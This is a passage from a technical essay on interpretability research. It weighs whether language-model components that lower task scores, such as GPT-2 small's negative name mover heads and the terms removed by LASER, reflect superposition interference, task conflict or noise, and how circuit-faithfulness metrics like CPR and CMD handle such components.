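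3 × *p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3, always guessing its average value, *p*. The average error would be *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle is better whenever *p* is below 1/3. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the triangle's error is about 0.004, while the error from dropping feature 3 is about 0.048. Features 1 and 2 occur together on only one input in 400, so the triangle's errors on those inputs barely affect its average.

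Suppose a researcher tests the network only on inputs where features 1 and 2 are both active, and uses the reading of feature 1 as the task score. The score is 0.5 with feature 2 in place and 1 without it, so feature 2 has a contribution of −0.5. If the researcher instead tests the full range of inputs and uses the negative of the total error as the score, removing feature 2 raises the error from 0.004 to 0.051, so its contribution is +0.047.

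Feature 2 looks harmful only if the test pairs two features that rarely occur together and its score ignores whether the network still recovers feature 2. If the score on the same paired inputs were minus the total error, removing feature 2 would correct feature 1 but lose feature 2 altogether, raising the total error from 0.5 to 1.

More training data would not remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. As superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack by small input changes chosen to do as much harm as possible. A narrow test set can expose the same weakness by accident.

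However, features that often occur together should interfere less. In their experiments, the networks placed such features at right angles where they could. Interference therefore more plausibly explains harm on unusual combinations of features than on combinations common in the training text.

### How interference differs from task conflict

In task conflict, the harmful effect helps on some inputs, as the shared coefficient helps with task B in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem. In the triangle, feature 2 lowers the reading of feature 1, and this never helps. If feature 1 is inactive, its reading is 0 with or without this effect, and if it is active, the effect makes its reading less accurate.

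Feature 2 is still useful, so removing it would damage the network on other inputs. Removing a component involved in a task conflict would do the same, so researchers can't use this damage to tell the two explanations apart. To do that, they need to remove only the harmful connection from feature 2 to the reading of feature 1 and leave everything else that feature 2 does in place.

The two kinds of harm also survive training for different reasons. In a conflict, changing the shared coefficient would hurt one task at least as much as it helped the other. In the triangle, the three directions lie in a plane, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. Turning feature 2 until it is at right angles to feature 1 would change its overlap with feature 3 from −0.5 to −0.87. These differences lead to three predictions.

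| | Interference | Task conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sign across inputs | The effect does harm or nothing, and helps only by accident | The effect helps on one recognisable kind of input and does harm on another |
| More dimensions for the same features | The harm disappears | The harm remains unless the model learns to switch the effect off |
| Splitting the component into finer features | Researchers can cut the harmful connection at no cost | The same connection does the harm and the good |

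Interference can also help by accident. If other features had pushed the reading of feature 1 up to 1.5, feature 2 would bring it back to the correct value. This will happen often in a network with thousands of overlapping features, so finding both positive and negative contributions isn't enough to show a conflict. In a conflict, the sign should also be predictable from the content of new inputs. For example, head 10.1 in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "good" whether the answer should repeat the word or reverse it, so it helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

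With a third dimension, the three features can all be at right angles to each other, so every overlap falls to zero. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, each feature already has its own direction, so another dimension would change nothing. This prediction about width is hard to test in real models, because a wider model may store more features instead of spreading out the ones it has. When Elhage and colleagues gave their networks many more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned. A larger language model might also learn a switch that resolves a conflict. We therefore learn little from comparing a small model with a large one unless the features stay the same.

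Splitting a component requires a way to find its features. A common method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Feature 2 still overlaps with feature 1 even after its direction is found, so the interference remains. If one edits the residual stream to remove the part of feature 2 that lies along feature 1, the reading of feature 1 returns to 1, but the reading of feature 2 falls to 0.75. The harm disappears without side effects only if one changes just the input to the component that reads feature 1.

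The dictionary may also misrepresent the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that a dictionary can split one concept into several features, a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, and the dictionary never reproduces the model exactly. A clean separation into useful and harmful features might therefore come from the dictionary rather than the model. Researchers can check the result on the model's own neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons reproduce nearly all of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject, and that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features.

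### Evidence from trained networks

In a network with superposition, the weight between two unrelated features is usually nonzero because their directions overlap. Without superposition, it should be zero. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, and say that they either increase the loss or at least don't reduce it.

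Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first compares each weight with the one the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The second removes a single weight and measures the change in loss. This change is the weight's contribution if the task score is minus the loss, so under the second definition an interference weight is one whose contribution is zero or negative. The two definitions sometimes classify the same weight differently.

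Their simplest network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it again from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. This suggests a test for larger models. If a harmful connection comes from how the features were packed, it should usually change after retraining, whereas a conflict in the training data should tend to produce the same harm again. The test can miss interference, though, because in some of their setups both networks ended up with the same packing.

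A weight's size is a less reliable guide to whether it is useful or interference. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so discarding small weights would not separate the two. Measuring every weight's effect on the loss would, but this would take too much computation in a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections.

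The evidence from an actual language model is indirect. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, plotted how strongly each learned feature promotes each token. Olah and colleagues obtained similar plots from their toy networks, where they knew which weights were interference. The resemblance suggests that the language model has interference weights too, but it doesn't show that removing any particular one would improve the model. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

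In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models to have sparse circuits from the start. If interference causes many negative contributions, a model with few connections should have fewer negative contributions than an ordinary model of equal ability. This comparison would be a useful test, provided the sparse model isn't just worse at storing features.

Interference remains a hypothesis for why specific attention heads hurt performance. The studies of heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small don't trace the heads' negative contribution to overlapping features, and copy suppression explains much of what 10.7 does without requiring interference. Interference could also be involved in the harmful heads in SmolLM3, whose function is unknown.

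### Low-rank weight reduction

Some of the largest gains from removing part of a language model come from a method called LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, removed parts of single weight matrices instead of heads or neurons. Any matrix is a sum of simple terms:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the input along one direction, *v*, and writes along another, *u*. The singular value σ measures how strong the term is. LASER keeps the strongest terms and deletes the rest, with no further training.

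Sharma and colleagues used 20% of each dataset to search for the best matrix, layer and fraction of terms to keep, then measured accuracy on the other 80%. The table shows results for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers, numbered from zero. The project's website, *LASER*, lists the selected settings. In all six cases, the selected matrix was the input matrix of an MLP layer.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Layer | Terms kept |
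|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 | 27 | 1% |
| Facts (WikidataQA) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 | 27 | 1% |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 | 14 | 1% |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6 → 82.1 | 4.64 → 4.91 | 18 | 1% |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 1.24 → 1.27 | 24 | 1% |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 | 27 | 10% |

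Deleting 99% of the terms in a matrix nearly doubled the model's accuracy on CounterFact. On three of the tasks, however, the loss got worse even though accuracy rose. The deleted terms could have been noise left over from training, a conflicting answer that is useful elsewhere, or interference.

#### Noise from training

LASER deletes the weakest terms, which fits Sharma and colleagues' description of it as a kind of denoising. But deleting terms that were only random noise should not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and LASER made it slightly worse. When they reduced MLP input matrices in GPT-J, the model's perplexity on its own training data (*e* raised to the power of the average loss) rose from 4.8 to 5.0, which is an increase in average loss of about 0.04 nats per token.

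Weak terms can also carry useful information in other networks. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) uses a statistical test to identify singular values that look like those of a random matrix. Removing them from a small network that recognises handwritten digits lowered its accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%.

The supposed noise is also hard to locate. The best layer in GPT-J depends on the task, and different searches can select different layers for the same task. For FEVER, Sharma and colleagues selected layer 24, while a faster variant of their method, described in *Compress to Impress* (2025), selected layer 6. If very different deletions can help with the same task, a gain from one of them is weak evidence that the deleted part caused the problem.

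#### A conflicting answer

On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER, its original answer was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) found the same pattern in Pythia-1B in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. Given "Madrid is located in", the intact model assigned a probability of 0.499 to "the" and 0.079 to "Spain". After LASER, it assigned 0.027 to "the" and 0.300 to "Spain".

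When allowed to continue, the intact model wrote "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong part of it. "The" is a sensible word after "in", and the test counts it as a mistake only because the answer must come immediately. The deleted terms were therefore useful for ordinary text, so this is a task conflict.

Chen and colleagues reproduced the conflict in a two-layer transformer. In their training sequences, a trigger token is followed half the time by a target token, which differs between sequences and appears earlier in the text, and half the time by a generic token that is always the same. The trained model correctly gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5. When they removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. That layer therefore has a large negative contribution on a test where only the target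 counts as right, although the model needed its output for half of the training examples. Nothing in the input shows which token will come next, so the model can't learn when to switch the layer off.

Their analysis suggests why the MLP layer stores the generic token. Early in training, the MLP can learn from a few examples that this token follows the trigger, while the attention layer needs a number of examples proportional to vocabulary size. In models without MLP layers, the generic token instead ended up in the weakest terms of an attention matrix, and the researchers proved this for a very small linear model. A term with a small singular value can therefore still encode a real pattern in the training data.

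The conflict also affects the IOI task. Early in Pythia-1B's training, LASER raised the probability of the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%. Perhaps the extra examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so only the damage from the deletion remains.

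#### Interference between facts

LASER deletes more than generic words. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the weak terms of the matrix. On questions where LASER had corrected the model's answer, this version sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the right and wrong answers conflict in the full matrix, and that combining them produces a generic word.

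Interference could produce such wrong answers, since a question about one person doesn't need another person's language. It would fit the finding that LASER helps most with facts that are rare in the training data, because errors on rare facts add little to the average loss. But the wrong answer might be a reasonable guess. A model that knows little about a name may do well on average by predicting a common language, and deleting the guess would then hurt performance on other names. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to find the directions that store the right and wrong answers and measure whether they overlap. Sharma and colleagues didn't do this, and they list why wrong answers accumulate in the weak terms as an open question.

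So conflict explains the generic words better than interference does, but the cause of the more specific wrong answers is unknown. Some of the deleted terms may be noise, but noise is the least likely explanation for them as a whole.

### Making the claim testable

Critics can object that "interference" is just a name for whatever researchers fail to explain. Any large network has many overlapping directions, so researchers can nearly always find some overlap to blame for a harmful component. If they also call a connection interference because it makes no sense to them, the label depends on their understanding as much as on the network. A component that looks like interference might serve a task that nobody has tested.

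Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give an example of a convincing but false explanation. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI sentences and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active when the model failed. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. The obvious explanation was that an irrelevant meaning of "keys" was interfering with the choice of name.

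They then removed the feature from the residual stream, and accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy should have risen if the feature had caused the failures. When they repeated the analysis on five random samples of sentences, the model always did badly with "the keys", but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one sample.

The result rules out the simplest version of the explanation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that several features might cause the failures together, or that the damage might occur before layer 8, where they removed the feature. The failures also may not involve the wrong name, because Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. The model might have continued "gave the keys to" with "the", as in the conflict that Chen and colleagues describe.

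As the triangle shows, a testable claim would identify the harmful feature and the feature whose reading it distorts, and use the overlap between them to predict the size of the effect. If the overlap is −0.5 and the harmful feature has a strength of 0.8, cutting the connection should raise the other reading by 0.4. A much smaller change would be evidence against the explanation, as would finding that the model does worse without the connection on a recognisable kind of input.

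Even this second test has a limit, because some interference may be useful. Elhage and colleagues found that when features that often occur together have to overlap, networks tend to give them a positive overlap, so that each feature raises the reading of the other. This may help the model because one feature is evidence for the other. Olah and colleagues add that training may slightly favour some interference weights if the features aren't perfectly separated. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how much worse the model must get on other inputs before they call the effect useful, and compare the damage with that from cutting random connections of the same size.

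## Whether a circuit should include the components that hurt the task

Researchers who find a component that hurts performance on a task have to decide whether to include it in their explanation of how the model performs the task. For language models, that explanation is usually a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out the task. They test the circuit by ablating everything else. Whether the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small belong in the IOI circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain.

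If the aim is to find out what makes the model succeed, there is a case for leaving the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, out of the circuit. They play no part in detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it or copying the other name. Without them, the model would reach "Mary" by the same steps and with a larger lead. Head 10.7 also suppresses copied words in all kinds of text, so including it adds a mechanism much more general than the task. On this view, a circuit can score higher than the model without being faulty, because it is supposed to contain only the parts that produce the right answer.

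If the aim is to explain everything that shapes the output, a circuit that omits the negative heads may describe a model that does the task better than the real one. The omission matters most when the model fails, because the explanation then has to cover the parts that push towards the wrong answer. It also matters for predicting the effects of interventions. The negative heads suppress less once the name mover heads are removed, so a circuit without the negative heads mispredicts the effect of that removal.

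Both aims are reasonable, but they require different circuits. Mueller and colleagues note that studies often mix them, for example by selecting every component with a large effect, whether it helps or hurts the task, and then judging the circuit by how well it performs.

### The IOI circuit with and without its negative heads

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup heads, two induction heads and one duplicate token head. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the whole model's, while the naive circuit's was within 0.1 of it. By this measure alone, the naive circuit is the better explanation.

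However, the match probably comes partly from errors that cancel. The naive circuit leaves out the two negative heads, which raises the logit difference, and eleven heads that copy names or help to detect the repetition, which should lower it. It could therefore come close to the model's score without containing everything that affects that score.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. Let *F* be the mean logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

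|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

and it should be small for every *K*.

A hypothetical model with three heads shows what this test adds. Head A contributes 4 to the logit difference. Head B contributes 1, or 3.5 if A is missing. Head N subtracts 1, or 0.8 if A is missing.

| | Score with A | Gap to the model | Score without A | Gap to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (A, B and N) | 4.0 | | 2.7 | |
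| Circuit with A only | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Circuit with A and B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

A circuit containing only A matches the model perfectly until A is removed. B then takes over in the model, but the circuit has no components left.

There are too many possible sets *K* to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. On the random sets and the classes, the full circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive circuit scored far below it. But the greedy search found sets for which the full circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. Neither circuit is therefore complete, although this is harder to show for the full circuit.

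The naive circuit's failure is better evidence for including the backup heads than for including the negative ones. The circuit scored too low after heads were removed, and adding heads that lower the score would not normally fix that. The missing backup heads are a more likely cause. Without the name mover heads, the naive circuit has no heads left that copy the answer, while the model still has eight.

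The completeness test can also miss negative components. If the parts of a network don't interact, removing the same parts from the circuit and the model changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. A circuit could omit one part that adds 2 to the score and another that subtracts 2 and still pass every version of the test, because the test removes only parts that are in the circuit. Ablating the omitted parts one at a time in the whole model would reveal both.

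Wang and colleagues' third criterion, minimality, rules out unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the score, at least after some other heads have been removed. They measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so a harmful head could pass as easily as a helpful one. Every head in their circuit, including the negative heads, changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, so the negative heads belong in the circuit by this standard.

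### Separate scores for the two aims

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, with a separate score for each aim. Both scores start from the same definition of faithfulness:

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the fully ablated model has a faithfulness of 0, and one that matches the whole model has a faithfulness of 1. The benchmark replaces each ablated component's output with its output on an input that has a different right answer, so *m*(∅) can be well below zero. If the logit difference is 3 for the whole model and −3 for the fully ablated one, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and one with a logit difference of 9 has a faithfulness of 2.

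Faithfulness also depends on how large the circuit is, and researchers choose the size more or less arbitrarily. Mueller and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges (the connections between components). They plot the results as a curve and calculate two areas, where *k* is the share of edges in the circuit:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it suits the search for what makes the model succeed.
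- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*, is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, so it suits the search for everything that shapes the output.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges can have a higher logit difference than the whole model. If every edge helped, faithfulness would rise steadily from 0 to 1, and CPR could not exceed 1. On IOI, the best method in the benchmark reached a CPR of 3.20 for the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1 and gets a quarter of the weight in CPR, so the faithfulness of the smaller circuits must have averaged almost 4.

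Ablation can overstate how much an edge hurts the task when the replacement output comes from a sentence with a different answer. Suppose "Mary" is the right answer and a suppressing head lowers its logit by 1. In a sentence where "John" is the right answer, the head lowers the logit of "John" by 1 instead. Swapping in the head's output from that sentence raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2, although the head had been reducing it by only 1.

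The leading method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates every edge's contribution at once instead of ablating the edges one by one. It takes the difference between an edge's value on the original input and its value on the replacement input, and multiplies this by the gradient, which measures how strongly the task score responds to small changes in that value. Because the gradient can vary between the two inputs, the method averages it over several steps from one to the other. The score is positive for an edge that seems to help and negative for one that seems to hurt.

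For CPR, Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores, so harmful edges come last. For CMD, they use the edges with the largest absolute scores, whether helpful or harmful. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the same method produced circuits that far outscored the model with the first ranking (CPR of 1.85) and stayed very close to it with the second (CMD of 0.03). A method that learns which edges to keep by preserving the model's predictions also had a CMD of 0.03, but its CPR was only 0.97, as one would expect of circuits that imitate the model.

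### Whether CMD penalises correct answers

To compare the two rankings, suppose a network has four parts that contribute 3, 2, 1 and −2.5 to the task score and don't interact. The whole network scores 3.5, and ablating everything brings the score to 0. For simplicity, the example averages over the four circuit sizes instead of calculating areas.

| Parts in the circuit | Highest signed score first | Faithfulness | Largest absolute score first | Faithfulness |
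|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 1.43 | 3, −2.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.71 | 3, −2.5, 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |
| **CPR** | | **1.25** | | **0.68** |
| **CMD** | | **0.32** | | **0.32** |

CPR is clearly better for the signed order, which adds the harmful part last. CMD is the same for both orders because they share the first circuit, and after that the signed order's total overshoot of the whole network's performance equals the absolute order's total undershoot.

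Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. If a method gives a harmful component its true score, the absolute ranking adds that component early, faithfulness drops, and CMD gets worse. A method that missed the component and scored it zero would add it last and avoid the drop.

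In the example, a method that overlooks the harmful part ranks the parts in the same order as the signed ranking, so both score 0.32. Correctly detecting the harmful part therefore doesn't affect the score, though this result changes with the size of that part.

| Contribution of the harmful part | CMD if the method misses it | CMD if the method finds it |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| −2.2 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
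| −2.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| −2.9 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

So the objection is correct for some networks but not in general. The method that finds the harmful part scores worse at −2.2, but it scores better at −1.5 and −2.9 because the other method's circuits leave that part out and overshoot.

The problem comes more from the ranking than from the definition of CMD, which measures only how close each circuit comes to the model. With the original contributions, the closest circuits for each size are 3 alone, then 3 and 1, then 3, 2 and −2.5, then all four parts. Their CMD is 0.14, less than half the CMD from either ranking, but finding them requires knowing the signs. The circuit of 3 and 1 comes close only because the parts it omits, 2 and −2.5, nearly cancel. The components omitted from the naive IOI circuit may also nearly cancel. A low CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes everything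 that affects the output.

Edin and colleagues made their objection while presenting their own method, which also estimates contributions from gradients but corrects for interactions between components. One such interaction occurs when an attention head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. Blocking either word shifts the attention to the other, so both appear unimportant. Their method raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13, and reached 3.54 for Gemma-2 on IOI, but did about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. They suggest that it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, a distinction that does not affect the absolute ranking. The objection favours their own method, but the example shows that it has some merit.

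### Requiring a share of helpful edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to improve CMD without excluding harmful edges. They observed that ranking by absolute score can select too many harmful edges, so they first filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive edges, then chose the rest by absolute score. In the four-part example, requiring at least two thirds of the parts in each circuit, rounded up, to be positive gives faithfulness values of 0.86, 1.43, 0.71 and 1.00 and lowers CMD from 0.32 to 0.21.

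The benefit was small and uneven in real models. Nikankin and colleagues combined the fixed share with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges together to maximise their total score. The usual greedy method adds edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. The team chose the best share for each model and task on validation data, then measured CMD (lower is better) on test data.

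| Model and task | Greedy selection | Integer programming with a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

CMD improved in four of the six cases, by less than 5% each time, but the fixed share probably didn't cause the improvement. In those four cases, integer programming had exactly the same validation score with and without the share, so the share seems to have changed nothing. It made a difference only in the other two cases, where the combined method did worse than greedy selection on the test data.

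The fixed share had larger effects when Nikankin and colleagues used it with greedy selection. On the validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, it nearly halved CMD, from 0.0411 to 0.0221. But it helped in only three of the six cases, so there is no strong evidence that one rule for balancing helpful and harmful edges works across models.

All these rankings depend on estimated scores, and even the signs of those scores are uncertain. When Nikankin and colleagues computed the scores on ten samples of data from the same task, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Both figures count only edges whose average score wasn't practically zero. A researcher who used only one sample could therefore classify some edges as harmful that would look helpful on another sample.

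These percentages depend on the number of samples, because each additional sample is another chance for the sign to change. An edge whose score is two standard errors above zero has about a one in five chance of being negative at least once in ten independent samples. The percentages also don't show how large the unstable edges' scores are. If most of them are near zero, their sign changes hardly matter for the circuit.

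Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrapping to filter out unstable edges. They drew ten new datasets by sampling the original with replacement, and kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely beyond a threshold on one side of zero. To set the interval's width, they divided the standard deviation of the score across the ten datasets by √10. But this standard deviation already estimates the score's uncertainty, so the interval is only about a third as wide as a 95% interval should be, and some edges with uncertain signs will get through.

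With greedy selection, however, the filter improved CPR in all six validation cases but made CMD worse in four. The largest change was for IOI in Qwen-2.5, where CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Removing edges whose sign is uncertain seems to help find circuits that perform well, but these edges may together account for a substantial part of what the model does.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, tested a combination of all three techniques on data the competitors had not seen. They suggest that the combination may keep circuits closer to the model by suppressing edges with strong but inconsistent effects. On IOI, its CMD was only 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for standard EAP-IG.

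### Finding the negative heads automatically

Researchers must find a harmful component before they can decide whether to include it. Earlier automated methods struggled to find the negative name mover heads. One likely reason is that a method discards harmful components if it keeps only those whose ablation lowers the task score.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, found the negative heads without using a task score. They took five IOI sentences and five similar sentences in which a third person does the giving, so no name is clearly the right answer. They trained a sparse autoencoder to represent every attention head's output on these sentences in terms of 200 features, and labelled each output with its strongest feature. They looked for heads with many labels that appeared only on the IOI sentences.

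A head that lowers the right name's logit can stand out in this way as easily as one that raises it, because the method measures only whether the head behaves differently when the task is present. Determining whether a head helps or hurts therefore still requires an ablation or a signed score. The method may also select heads that respond to the difference between the sentences without affecting the answer. O'Neill and Bui judged their results by how well they matched circuits that other researchers had identified, including the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues, so any selected head missing from those circuits would count as an error.

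Methods that compute signed scores, such as EAP-IG, can identify harmful edges directly. The harder problem is deciding which of these edges to include and how far to trust the signs of their scores.

### When a circuit appears to outscore the model

A faithfulness above 1 does not always mean that the circuit performs better than the model. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain how a one-billion-parameter language model answers a single question. Their task score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, faithfulness often rose above 1 or fell below 0 as they added edges to a circuit. The table shows three examples.

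| Question | Whole model | Model on the corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, the circuit outscores the model, but its faithfulness is as high as 2.15 only because the model's scores on the original and corrupted questions differ by 0.12. On question 2, the circuit scores lower than the model but still has a faithfulness above 1, because the model scores higher on the corrupted question than on the original. This makes the denominator negative, so any circuit that scores lower than the model gets a faithfulness above 1.

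Wu and Barez therefore propose a score derived from CMD, which they call normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|*m*(*M*) − *m*(*C*)| / |*m*(*M*) − *m*(corrupted)|, 1)

The measure is 1 if the circuit performs the same as the model, and it falls by the same amount whether the circuit does better or worse by a given margin. It can't fall below 0. The three circuits in the table score 0, 0.68 and 0.

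This makes sense for explaining a particular answer. On question 1, the model gives the right option less probability than the average wrong one, and a circuit that gives it more can't explain why. But because of the lower limit, a circuit that far outperforms the model and one that can't do the task at all may both score 0, so a researcher can't tell from the score whether they have isolated the helpful parts or found nothing useful.

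In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) similarly attribute extreme results on individual inputs largely to the definition of faithfulness rather than to defects in the circuit. They found that a circuit that matches the model well on average can appear to fail badly on some inputs, mostly those where the model's own score changes little between the original and corrupted versions.

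### How much the choice of circuit can vary

The same study also found that EAP-IG could produce noticeably different circuits from new samples of the same task, a problem unrelated to dividing by small numbers. EAP-IG averages gradients over steps between two inputs, weighting every step equally. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation by weighting each step by how much the edge's value changes during it. They still ranked edges by absolute score, so the more stable circuits don't necessarily contain fewer harmful edges.

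Rewording the prompts made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on choosing a singular or plural verb, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. If an edge helps with one template and hurts with another, its average score over both may be close to zero, so a circuit built from average scores may leave it out.

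Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason to be cautious. In that study, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy token sequences, varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but edges found only with one type of token also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

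Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different sets of edges can carry out the same computation, and that an algorithm may find a different set each time. They also trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests did detect that difference. But they varied token frequency rather than prompt wording, so the templates may still use different mechanisms. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would help settle this.

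A single extracted circuit is therefore weak evidence about whether a harmful component belongs in it. A harmful edge may be missing because the algorithm happened to select a different set of edges, or present because the edge happened to get a large score on that sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide which edges it needs. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the algorithm didn't select. In the copying experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. It can also restore harmful edges that a signed ranking excluded, so researchers may test a different circuit from the one they selected.

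## What a beneficial removal shows and how to report it

Whether or not a circuit includes a component that hurts the task, researchers have to decide what the gain from removing it shows. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. Removing the component raised the task score.
2. So the component lowers the score on this task.
3. So the component is harmful.
4. So the model is better without it.

The experiment itself supports only the first statement. The others need further evidence.

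| Conclusion | What else it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The component lowers the score on this task | The gain recurs on new inputs and doesn't come from the replacement value | The gain was luck, or the replacement pushed towards the right answer |
| The component is harmful | The component has no use elsewhere that makes up for the damage | Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small hurts the IOI task but improves predictions on ordinary text |
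| The model is better without it | The gain matters in practice and outweighs any losses in everything people use the model for | Removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raises the logit difference, but IOI accuracy is already 99.3% |

### Gains that arise by chance

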